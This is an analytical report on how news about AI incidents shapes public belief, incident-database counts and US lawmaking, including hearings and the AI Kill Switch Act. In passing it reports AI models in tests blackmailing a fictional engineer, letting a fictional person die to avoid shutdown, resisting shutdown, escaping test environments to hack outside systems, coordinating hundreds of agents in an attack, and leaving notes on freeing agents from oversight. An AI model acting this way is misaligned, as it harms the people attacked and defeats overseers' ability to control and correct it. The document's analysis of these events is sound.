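No published study seems to have tested what people know about a particular AI incident, or how a correction to a false AI story affects readers. Pollsters do not seem to have asked how many people have heard of the blackmail test or the Hugging Face intrusion. Hoes and Gilardi asked about belief in falsehoods, but the falsehoods were unrelated to AI. Their question could show whether frightening headlines make people more gullible in general, but not whether those people think an AI has killed a drone operator.

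The gap between public and expert opinion is a poor substitute for direct evidence that coverage changes beliefs. Brauner and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge scenarios about what AI might do. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when deciding how good a scenario was overall, so part of the disagreement is about values, and correcting factual errors in news coverage wouldn't remove it. Academic experts also have careers in the field, which may make them judge it more favorably.

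The nearest evidence on what readers learn comes from science news. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) gave some freelance professionals an incentive to attract attention when writing about scientific findings, then showed people what they wrote. The attention-seeking versions contained much less information but no more factual errors. They led interested readers to look for more information and learn more, but most readers did not look further and seem to have learned less. If AI news works the same way, the typical poorly informed reader would know that a model threatened an engineer but not that the engineer was fictional. A survey that tested only for false statements could miss this reader, who might remember only what the headline said.

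An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take a new staged test from a system card, before the press had covered it, because many participants would already know the 2025 blackmail story. They would assign people at random to six groups:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing about the test |
| B | An accurate story that includes the set-up |
| C | The same story without the set-up |
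| D | The story without the set-up, and a correction three days later |
| E | A story that wrongly claims the testers ordered the model to misbehave |
| F | The story with the false order, and a correction three days later |

A month later, everyone would answer factual questions, such as whether the victim was real and who had written the model's instructions. They would also estimate how likely such behavior is in ordinary use, how bad it would be and how soon it might happen, and say who should prevent it. Results from groups C and E would show how much each kind of error misleads people, and results from D and F would show how much of that effect a correction undoes.

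All four should be compared with group B. An accurate story about an AI that blackmails people in a test ought to worry some readers, and comparing the others with group A would count that justified worry as damage. Earlier experiments suggest that the influence left after a correction is about a tenth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 9,400 in total. If a fifth of the participants dropped out before the follow-up, they would have to recruit just under 12,000, about a thousand more than Hoes and Gilardi did.

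## How do news stories become statistics about AI incidents?

News stories about AI also become statistics through incident databases, which are public lists of harms and near-harms that people or software compile mostly from news reports. Someone who wants to know whether AI did more harm this year than last will probably find a count from one of these databases. Three that researchers often use are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository and the OECD's monitor.

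### How an article becomes an entry

Anyone can send an article to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor decides what to do with it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which somebody suffered or narrowly escaped harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. Editors check that an entry matches its sources but don't investigate whether the sources are right, so many entry titles contain words such as "reportedly". They attach later articles about the same event to the existing entry, so a second newspaper's story or a lawsuit should not create a second incident.

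A small number of people make most of the submissions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors came across an article and sent it in. The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. It accepts controversies as well as incidents and does not publish its contributors' names.

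The OECD automates almost every step of turning news stories into statistics about AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the groups concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the group gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen from the highest-ranked outlets.

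This procedure treats copies of a story as independent evidence. Suppose nine sites run a wire story that presents a staged test as a real attack, and a tenth explains the set-up. The nine will outweigh the tenth, even though they all come from one source. The three articles behind the summary could also be the same agency story published by three outlets. The OECD does not verify the articles and warns users that the monitor may contain errors.

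The table shows how large the databases are. The middle row comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which used the entries to study how companies and authorities respond to AI failures.

| Entries | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (Agarwal and Nene) | 657 | 905 | – |
| In the 2026 study by Popchanovska and colleagues | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
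| Mid-2026 (Mengesha and colleagues) | 1,460 | – | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, mainly because the two collect and count incidents differently. They also define incidents differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that there was still no consensus definition in July 2025.

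### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

Differences at each filter multiply. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and a subtle harm has a 30% chance (both numbers are invented). About 53% of the dramatic harms would enter the database, but fewer than 0.1% of the subtle ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain more than 700 dramatic harms for every subtle one.

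Harms enter incident statistics easily when they are sudden, new, obviously caused by AI, and suffered by individuals who speak English and can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral, forcing the company to make a statement. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

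The databases' contents fit this account. Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's entries in May 2024 concerned the United States alone. They also found that American and British outlets dominated the AI Incident Database's sources, with the Guardian ranked first. But the databases can't show how many harms they miss, because unreported harms don't appear in them.

### When entries rise and harm does not

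A rise in news coverage can look exactly like a rise in harm. In this invented example, AI harms the same number of people in both years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that the news reports | 5% | 10% |
| Database entries per reported harm | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Database entries** | **50** | **150** |
| Uses of AI | 1 million | 2 million |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |

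A headline could truthfully report that recorded AI incidents had tripled even if AI had become half as dangerous per use. The OECD's incident count can rise because its software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that it will probably misclassify later articles as separate events. If a man dies in March, his family sues in August, and a magazine publishes a long feature in December, his death can become three entries.

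Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's AI incident monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but two entries that did not describe individual events accounted for nearly all of the increase in the estimated number of harmful conversations. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the software estimate of the harmful conversations they described rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. One of the two entries was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

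Mengesha and colleagues estimated the real trend from that statement and from figures on how many people use chatbots. They estimated that conversations in which Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the team's model gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen. It is still much better evidence about the trend than the increase from 8 entries to 77.

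Incident counts can also understate harm. A harm that has become common stops being news, so new entries may level off while the harm spreads. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and platform data instead of incident reports to measure harms as widespread as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

The AI Incident Database grew fairly steadily, by roughly 30 to 35 entries a month between May 2024 and mid-2026, even though AI use rose enormously. That pace may partly reflect how much a small group of people can find and edit.

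### What the number of reports means

The number of reports attached to an incident is not a reliable measure of how much attention it got. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 4,743 reports between them. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of about five. Most submitters had sent in only one report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, had sent in hundreds. An incident that interests one of those people can collect many reports even if few people read about it.

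Editors also leave out copies. Atherton and McGregor advise against adding "redundant syndications" and against relying on rewrites that contain no new reporting. This is sensible for collecting evidence, but a wire story on 200 sites might have two reports while a local dispute that an editor follows closely might have 20. Measuring attention would require counting the sites that carried a story, or preferably their readers.

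The AI Incident Database's entry on Ars Technica's invented quotations, *Incident 1392*, lists five reports. Ars Technica wrote two of them, its retraction notice and a later explanation of its policy on AI. The other three are from 404 Media, Futurism and Jezebel. The entry does not include TheWrap's report on the dismissal.

### Entries that may not belong

Nobody seems to have published a large audit of misclassified entries. Agarwal and Nene examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. Two were about companies training AI on other people's images or videos, and one was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Six entries are too few to estimate an error rate, and Agarwal and Nene chose only entries marked as global. AIAAIC might also reply that it sets out to record controversies.

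The OECD's hazards cause more confusion. The monitor includes a 2025 OECD entry on ground tests of an American combat drone, and OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), which states that no harm occurred. Both fit the OECD's definition of a hazard because an autonomous weapon could plausibly hurt someone. But hazards make up 37% of the monitor's 14,530 entries, so anyone who quotes all the entries as "incidents" is counting announcements of weapons tests alongside deaths.

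*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to discard reports without an actual harm and to merge duplicates within and between the three databases. This left 9,001 incidents. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor, a third fewer than the 9,218 it had listed months earlier. Some of the missing entries were presumably sound but duplicated in the other databases, so the drop is not an error rate.

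Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove duplicates between databases, so a well-known incident could count three times in their results. They also used only one article per entry, from which a language model extracted what people had done in response. Another model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and rated 87% as faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim, as also happens when people rewrite news.

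### One affair, several entries

The AI Incident Database has separate entries for the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh (Incident 1373) and the false quotations in Ars Technica's story about it (Incident 1392). The incidents involved different people, AI systems and harms, so two entries seem right, and an editor's note connects them. When Ars Technica fired its reporter, the editors added an article about the dismissal to Incident 1392 rather than creating a third entry. A human editor wrote the description, and software assigned the risk category, "false or misleading information".

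The OECD's entry on the quotations is titled after the firing. Its software probably built the entry from a new wave of articles about the firing, after the four-day window for collecting articles about the retraction had closed. The two databases also differ on which AI was involved. The AI Incident Database names only ChatGPT, which is consistent with the reporter's account of where the quotations came from. The OECD entry's machine-written explanation also lists an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code. A tally of incidents by company could therefore include this one under Anthropic or not, depending on the database.

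The 2023 story about a drone killing its operator appears to have no entry in either database, though an entry under an unexpected title would be easy to miss. The AI Incident Database's editors would normally reject it under their current rules, because Atherton and McGregor exclude thought experiments in which no event took place. The OECD's present software, given only the first evening's headlines, might well have classified it as a hazard.

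Databases differ in how they handle a story that turns out to be wrong. Atherton and McGregor, for example, tell editors of the AI Incident Database to revise the entry, and to reclassify or remove it if the evidence no longer shows that AI was involved. Editors can choose whether to add a dated note about the correction. Researchers who downloaded the data earlier still have the old version, so their totals still include any entry that was later removed.

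The OECD's software writes each event's summary when it adds the event. If a correction appears within four days, the software can group it with the event's other articles, but may leave the summary unchanged. It may treat a later correction as a separate event or discard it as irrelevant. The monitor's summary of Anthropic's break-ins, for example, gives the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew. Since newspapers corrected only about 2% of the flawed stories in Maier's study, most errors will never lead to a correction that a database could include.

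### Where the counts go next

An OECD presentation, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, describes the monitor as widely used by policymakers and researchers. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance among the uses for incident data. Agarwal, who works for India's Ministry of Communications, and Nene cited gaps in the databases to argue for international reporting standards.

The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. These shares don't rise merely because the press writes more about AI. But they still measure press attention, so a surge of stories about child safety lowers the share for privacy even if just as many people lose their privacy as before.

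Allmendinger and colleagues used the databases to check whether companies' filings had mentioned the kinds of harm that their AI went on to cause. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about their important risks. The team could compare filings from before and after an incident in 1,901 cases, and in half of these the company never mentioned that kind of risk. Filings mentioned the relevant risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of those involving harm to society, such as disinformation.

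Selection bias affects some of these results more than others. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026. Changes in news coverage could explain part of that fall. If reporters write more about chatbots that give false answers, a risk Alphabet already warns investors about, the databases gain incidents that count as disclosed. The undisclosed share also fell sharply within categories such as discrimination, which shows that companies did start to disclose more. The gap between system failures and harms to society is harder to attribute to the press, because it also appears in comparisons of different incidents at the same company.

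The counts are least defensible as a safety ranking. A company with many products and users will have many entries, and Atherton and McGregor warn against comparing companies or sectors without knowing how much people use their systems. They add that a company's total can change just because editors merged two versions of its name.

### Is an imperfect public record better than the companies' own?

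Defenders of the databases can point out that companies rarely volunteer the information. Companies reported the incident in their filings in only 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 cases that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database has invited developers and users of AI systems to respond publicly to entries about them, but Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of new incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no duty to publish them. Google did not announce that Gemini had hacked three companies until the Wall Street Journal asked.

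Mengesha and colleagues add that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. This holds for a broad category such as harmful chatbot responses, which has 77 entries compared with an estimated 4 million cases. The minimum is less reliable for rare, widely reported events such as deaths, where three real cases can produce dozens of entries.

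The 1.7% figure also makes companies look more secretive than they are, because investor filings are an odd place to announce an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their 2026 break-ins in blog posts and long reports, and later news stories depended on those disclosures. The key figures behind the chatbot estimate also came from OpenAI, because no newspaper could have counted the conversations.

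The databases are therefore better at showing that a kind of harm exists, and company data are better at showing how often it happens. Outsiders can check a database entry by opening its sources, but they can't check OpenAI's figure for users with suicidal thoughts. Reporting works better in road safety, where American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues rank such filings as the strongest kind of evidence, above anything they could compile from the news.

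## How does coverage reach policymakers, and what do they do with it?

Unlike other readers, lawmakers can respond to an AI story by questioning a company's executives in public, pressing it for its records and writing laws it must obey. But few are specialists, and they learn most of what they know about AI from other people's accounts.

### What gets legislators' attention

Little is known about what policymakers weigh when they legislate on AI, according to *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state committee reports. Research on other political issues gives a rough idea. *Bottom Up?* tracked which issues different groups posted about in more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, and tested whose attention to an issue predicted the later attention of state legislators. Legislators consistently followed debates among members of Congress and responded strongly to the public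 in their own states. Regional media had a more moderate effect, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

This method may understate the influence of news, since members of Congress and the public get many of their topics from it. If a wire story about a chatbot prompts a senator to post, and a state legislator takes up the subject the next day, the method attributes the influence to the senator. The study also measures only which issues legislators discuss, so a legislator who repeats a false story and one who corrects it would count the same.

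*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. According to the researchers' summary, reposted by The Living Library, stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the background emails, and expert information did about as well.

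The summary describes stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the researchers counted clicks and webinar sign-ups, which measure interest rather than persuasion. The stories were also about real events. A vivid false story would presumably attract as many clicks, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would check it.

Briefings seem to have a more lasting effect. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a legislative caucus in a Southern state. He briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from 16 real ones, and compared these roughly 300 cases with 900 in which a legislator had not been briefed on a bill. The Niskanen Center presents the results optimistically, as showing that lawmakers follow informed expertise and take cues from colleagues who have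 it. Taking cues from colleagues would also help a mistake spread if those colleagues were misinformed.

The cases below all left a public record: a tweet, a hearing transcript, letters with footnotes and a bill. They show which claims reached which lawmakers, and in what form. They can't show how often lawmakers get AI wrong, because private briefings and staff memos rarely become public and the press rarely covers a senator who describes a model correctly. They probably also over-represent alarm, because an official who dismisses a warning as hype and does nothing leaves little record. All the lawmakers are American, so the cases may not reflect how other legislatures work.

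### The senator and the chemistry lesson

In March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut tweeted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He added that nobody had programmed it to, and that it had "decided to teach itself". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that every sentence was incorrect. Mitchell explains in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that ChatGPT is a statistical model of its training text, which included plenty of chemistry, and that no agent inside it decides anything.

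Murphy seems to have got the idea from a presentation rather than the news. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source who traced it to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of a campaign group called the Center for Humane Technology. According to a transcript of *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin told their audience that the new models had "suddenly taught themselves research grade chemistry". They said that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems built for the purpose, and that its makers learned this only after releasing it to more than 100 million people.

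Murphy kept most of this and toned down "research grade" to "advanced". But, as in the retellings of the Shambaugh story, he shifted responsibility from people to software. Harris and Raskin said that "we" had shipped the ability to the public, whereas Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT "made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". He also added the claim that ChatGPT had decided to learn.

Mitchell's reply was too sweeping as well. One fair reading of Murphy's claim is that nobody had written rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, which is true, and "We aren't ready" is an opinion. The Daily Beast went further and compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone. It also misidentified one of the underlying models, GPT-3.5, as GPT-3.4. But a general-purpose model had picked up useful chemistry, and some chemistry is dangerous. An official who relied on the Daily Beast's article would have better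 understood how ChatGPT learned, but would have been less aware of why that might matter.

Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and that his critics were trying to bully policymakers out of regulating technology. Mitchell found this ironic, because she and many of the other critics wanted the transparency rules he was promoting. The mistake doesn't seem to have shaped his later position. In a June 2025 essay, he accused AI companies of a "fraud" on the public and warned mainly about lost jobs (Perrigo, 2025, *TIME100 AI 2025*).

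Coverage reached the White House directly that same week. Time had published an opinion piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He wrote that many researchers, himself included, thought the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone would die. At a press conference, the Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy raised this with the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. According to Mitchell, he described an expert who says that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Doocy left out "most likely" and the condition that somebody first builds such an AI. Jean-Pierre replied that the government had a comprehensive process in place, so the question put an alarming claim on the record but led to no new policy.

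### One hearing and its sources

On June 25, 2025, a House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. The transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how varied a lawmaker's sources can be. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, drew on a clip from *The Matrix*, a Chicago television station's footage of an armed robot dog, a press report about a bunker, an Anthropic experiment, and a private conversation with Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and a witness at the hearing. He also presented a test in which his staff asked Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek for a blog post promoting anorexia, and only DeepSeek wrote one. One prompt can't show how often either model would refuse, but it was first-hand evidence and must have taken minutes to collect.

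Clark described the blackmail test before anyone asked about it. He told the committee that the company was fictional, that the model attempted blackmail in some scenarios, that the situation was extreme, and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world. He did not mention that the model had been instructed to consider long-term consequences and lacked other options. He also called the engineer an "executive".

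Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then brought up one of Clark's newsletters. He identified the model as "I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude" and said it had tried to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". ChatGPT and Claude come from different companies, and the instructions don't match the blackmail test as Anthropic described it. Dunn had probably confused that test with a separate experiment on whether models obey an order to shut down. But he emphasised that it was an experiment, which many headline writers had not. He also noticed that Claude used the damaging information without trying to verify it, which most reporters had missed.

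Dunn then asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, the blogger Zvi objects that publishing the research doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Clark had given a better answer earlier, when he said the situation was extreme and the behavior had not appeared outside tests. He didn't repeat it or correct the mix-up between ChatGPT and Claude. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

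Krishnamoorthi was less careful with a newer experiment. He said Anthropic had created an AI named Alex, which chose to let a human named Kyle die to save itself. Clark answered that models "sometimes" take such actions in extreme test scenarios. Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes", and Clark agreed. Nobody mentioned that Kyle, like the engineer, was fictional. Krishnamoorthi also turned one anecdote that Clark had told him privately into a general claim that Claude can guess what people leave out of their diaries, and Clark again had to add "sometimes".

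One claim became broader as it was repeated during the hearing. Krishnamoorthi cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released human-level AI. A few minutes later Mark Beall, a witness from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, credited him with the point and spoke of the architects of these systems "purchasing remote bunkers". Beall may have had other reports in mind, but listeners would probably have taken a remark about one planned bunker as evidence that several had been bought.

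Retelling can also make a question sound better informed than it was. In a passage that Zvi quotes, the commentator Peter Wildeford describes Dunn as asking about an Anthropic paper on blackmail "in a test scenario" and another paper on models that behave normally for months before changing. Dunn had cited a newsletter and asked only whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode". Clark brought up the research. Wildeford's version describes AI more accurately than Dunn did, but it misreports what Dunn said.

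None of these slips seems to have made it into a bill. The bill that Krishnamoorthi and the chairman introduced that day would bar federal use of Chinese and Russian models, and it followed the committee's own investigation of DeepSeek. Framing probably mattered more than error. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies three especially prominent frames in American AI policy: economic, geopolitical and ethical. This hearing used the geopolitical frame, starting with its title, and Clark fitted the blackmail test into it. "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," he said, before recommending tighter export controls on chips. His facts were mostly right, but the experiment hadn't tested the policy he used them to support.

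### What the 2026 letters cite

After the break-ins of 2026, members of Congress wrote to the companies, and the footnotes in their letters show which sources they were willing to cite under their own names.

| Letter | Sources cited | How it describes the way the models got online |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, to OpenAI, from a subcommittee's two leaders | OpenAI, Wired, Reuters, Business Insider | They exploited an unknown flaw in outside software |
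| August 10, to OpenAI, from 29 members | Hugging Face, OpenAI, Politico, Axios; Reuters in the text | They exploited an unknown flaw and moved through OpenAI's servers |
| August 10, to Anthropic, from 22 members | Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian | A misconfiguration left the test connected to the internet |
| August 10, to the Speaker of the House, from 19 members | None | OpenAI's escaped; Anthropic's "left the testing environment" |
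| September 2, to OpenAI, from one member | OpenAI's reply, talk and report; METR | They breached OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26 |

Andy Ogles, a Republican subcommittee chairman, and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, wrote the July letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They relied on OpenAI's statement for what the models had done and on Reuters for the claim that OpenAI's security team "eventually" discovered it. This was a good use of news, because Reuters had reported from its own sources that OpenAI took a week to notice, which the company had not volunteered. The letter was outdated in one detail, calling one of the models "pre-release" although OpenAI had by then added that it never intended to release that model.

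Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led the four later letters. In the letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the members correctly explained that a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet and that the testers had told the models they had no access. They also summarized AISI's case accurately, though they relied on the Guardian even though AISI had published its own report six days earlier.

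They also asked better questions than most of the coverage had. Anthropic had blamed its test set-up more than its models, partly because the models' written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had tested its explanation by rerunning the incidents under changed conditions, and whether there had been other incidents. A month later Anthropic published such reruns, withdrew its explanation and disclosed a fourth incident. The company may already have been planning this work before the letter, but careful readers could evidently find the weak point in its explanation from public documents.

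The same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to the Speaker asking for hearings with AI executives. They described OpenAI's models escaping, then wrote that Anthropic's models "left the testing environment to hack another entity". The words are defensible, and Anthropic itself later used similar ones about Mythos 5. But the letter omitted the misconfiguration, so the Speaker would naturally conclude that both companies' models had broken out. Of the 19 signatories, 17 had also signed the accurate letter to Anthropic, so they had the correct account, and the detail was lost when it was shortened to a sentence. They also wrote that OpenAI's model "reportedly" escaped, although OpenAI had announced the escape itself.

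The Office of Rep. Greg Casar handled unconfirmed news more carefully in the August letter to OpenAI. Reuters had reported that earlier tests included cases of disconnected monitoring systems, and that an agent had left notes on how others could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. The members attributed both claims to Reuters and asked OpenAI to describe each case. They also noted that it was unclear from public reporting whether there were two models or two versions of one, and asked for their names. Members of Congress have a better chance of getting such answers than reporters on deadline.

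OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and said OpenAI had still neither confirmed nor denied the disconnections. By then Casar could cite technical investigations, and the letter is far more specific than the earlier ones. It describes roughly 1,200 agents coordinating through an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. It acknowledges that METR's investigation covered a restricted period and relied on AI-assisted analysis that might contain errors. But Casar also selected from the documents, stressing that no agent alerted a human and leaving out that some refused to take part.

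None of the five letters cites an aggregator, a machine-written summary or an incident count. That is somewhat reassuring, but a footnote shows only which source an office chose to cite. An aide could learn of an event from a rewritten headline and then find a Wall Street Journal report on it to cite in the letter.

### Did the AI Kill Switch Act rest on an error?

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that they did so "in light of" OpenAI's admission. The disclosure may explain when they introduced the bill, but it can't have prompted them to write it. The text on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting date of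 July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and three before Hugging Face's.

The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users of their most powerful models and shut the models down. It generally covers systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order. Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days.

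Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage
- hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

No provision depends on a mistaken account of any event. Some of the triggers resemble behavior from staged tests, but a legislator could want a rule for an AI sabotaging its shutdown without believing that this has already happened in ordinary use.

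The drafters separated tests from incidents so carefully that the bill might not cover the break-ins. An event counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models all broke into real systems during tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that a test stops being a test once the model attacks outsiders' systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. Under that reading, Google could have kept quiet about Gemini without breaking the reporting rule. The bill would let the Secretary update the definitions of covered companies and technology, but not the definition of an incident.

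The sponsors still relied on the break-ins to make their case to the public. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the OpenAI incident and an earlier dispute over Anthropic's models. On August 6, CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported Lieu's view that the continuing hacks made the bill more urgent. The hacks may be a good reason to regulate AI companies, but they are a weaker argument for this bill as written unless Congress changes its testing exception.

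The press release also contained factual slips. It blamed only GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had described two models. It also said the Commerce Department used an export law to "shut down" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) more accurately reported that export controls had temporarily blocked access to them.

Another error passed from the lawmakers' press release into the news. The release quotes Hamza Chaudhry, "AI and National Security Lead" at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and then includes his job title in its list of organisations that support the bill. The BBC reproduced the list, including the job title, and described the entries as technology and AI safety groups. Another news report, which Lieu's office reposted as *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following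 OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), names only the four real groups. The error is harmless, but it shows that the BBC took the list from the press release without checking the names.

Abroad, "kill switch" had another meaning. After Washington abruptly restricted new models, foreign governments worried that it could cut them off from American technology. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of such a kill switch. A foreign official who saw only a headline about Lieu's bill might think it confirmed this fear, and would be partly right, since an order to shut down a model would presumably affect its users everywhere.

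### What else moves lawmakers

News is only one of several influences on these lawmakers, and the others often reach them first. Its clearest effect in these cases was to give Congress facts that the companies had not disclosed, such as how long OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, which came from original reporting by Reuters. The effect of copied stories is harder to see. They may have helped set the agenda by making members feel they had to address the break-ins, but accurate copies could have done the same.

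Companies can reach lawmakers without the press. Clark had met Krishnamoorthi and Dunn before the 2025 hearing, and his testimony gave members a first-hand account of the blackmail test, shaped by his employer's interests. In June 2026, a month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Clark told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Even the letters that criticise Anthropic and OpenAI rely mostly on what those companies chose to publish.

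There is good reason to suspect that advocacy groups influenced the Kill Switch Act. Several supplied quotations for the press release, so they must have known about the bill before the public did. Beall, whose group backed it, had testified in 2025 to the committee Moran sits on, and had urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI. That doesn't prove he persuaded anyone. Groups tend to back legislators who already agree with them, and experiments on lobbying have had mixed results. Moran had introduced an incident-reporting bill the month before, so his interest in the subject didn't begin with OpenAI's disclosure. Murphy's tweet is better evidence of an advocacy group's influence, because its wording closely follows the presentation.

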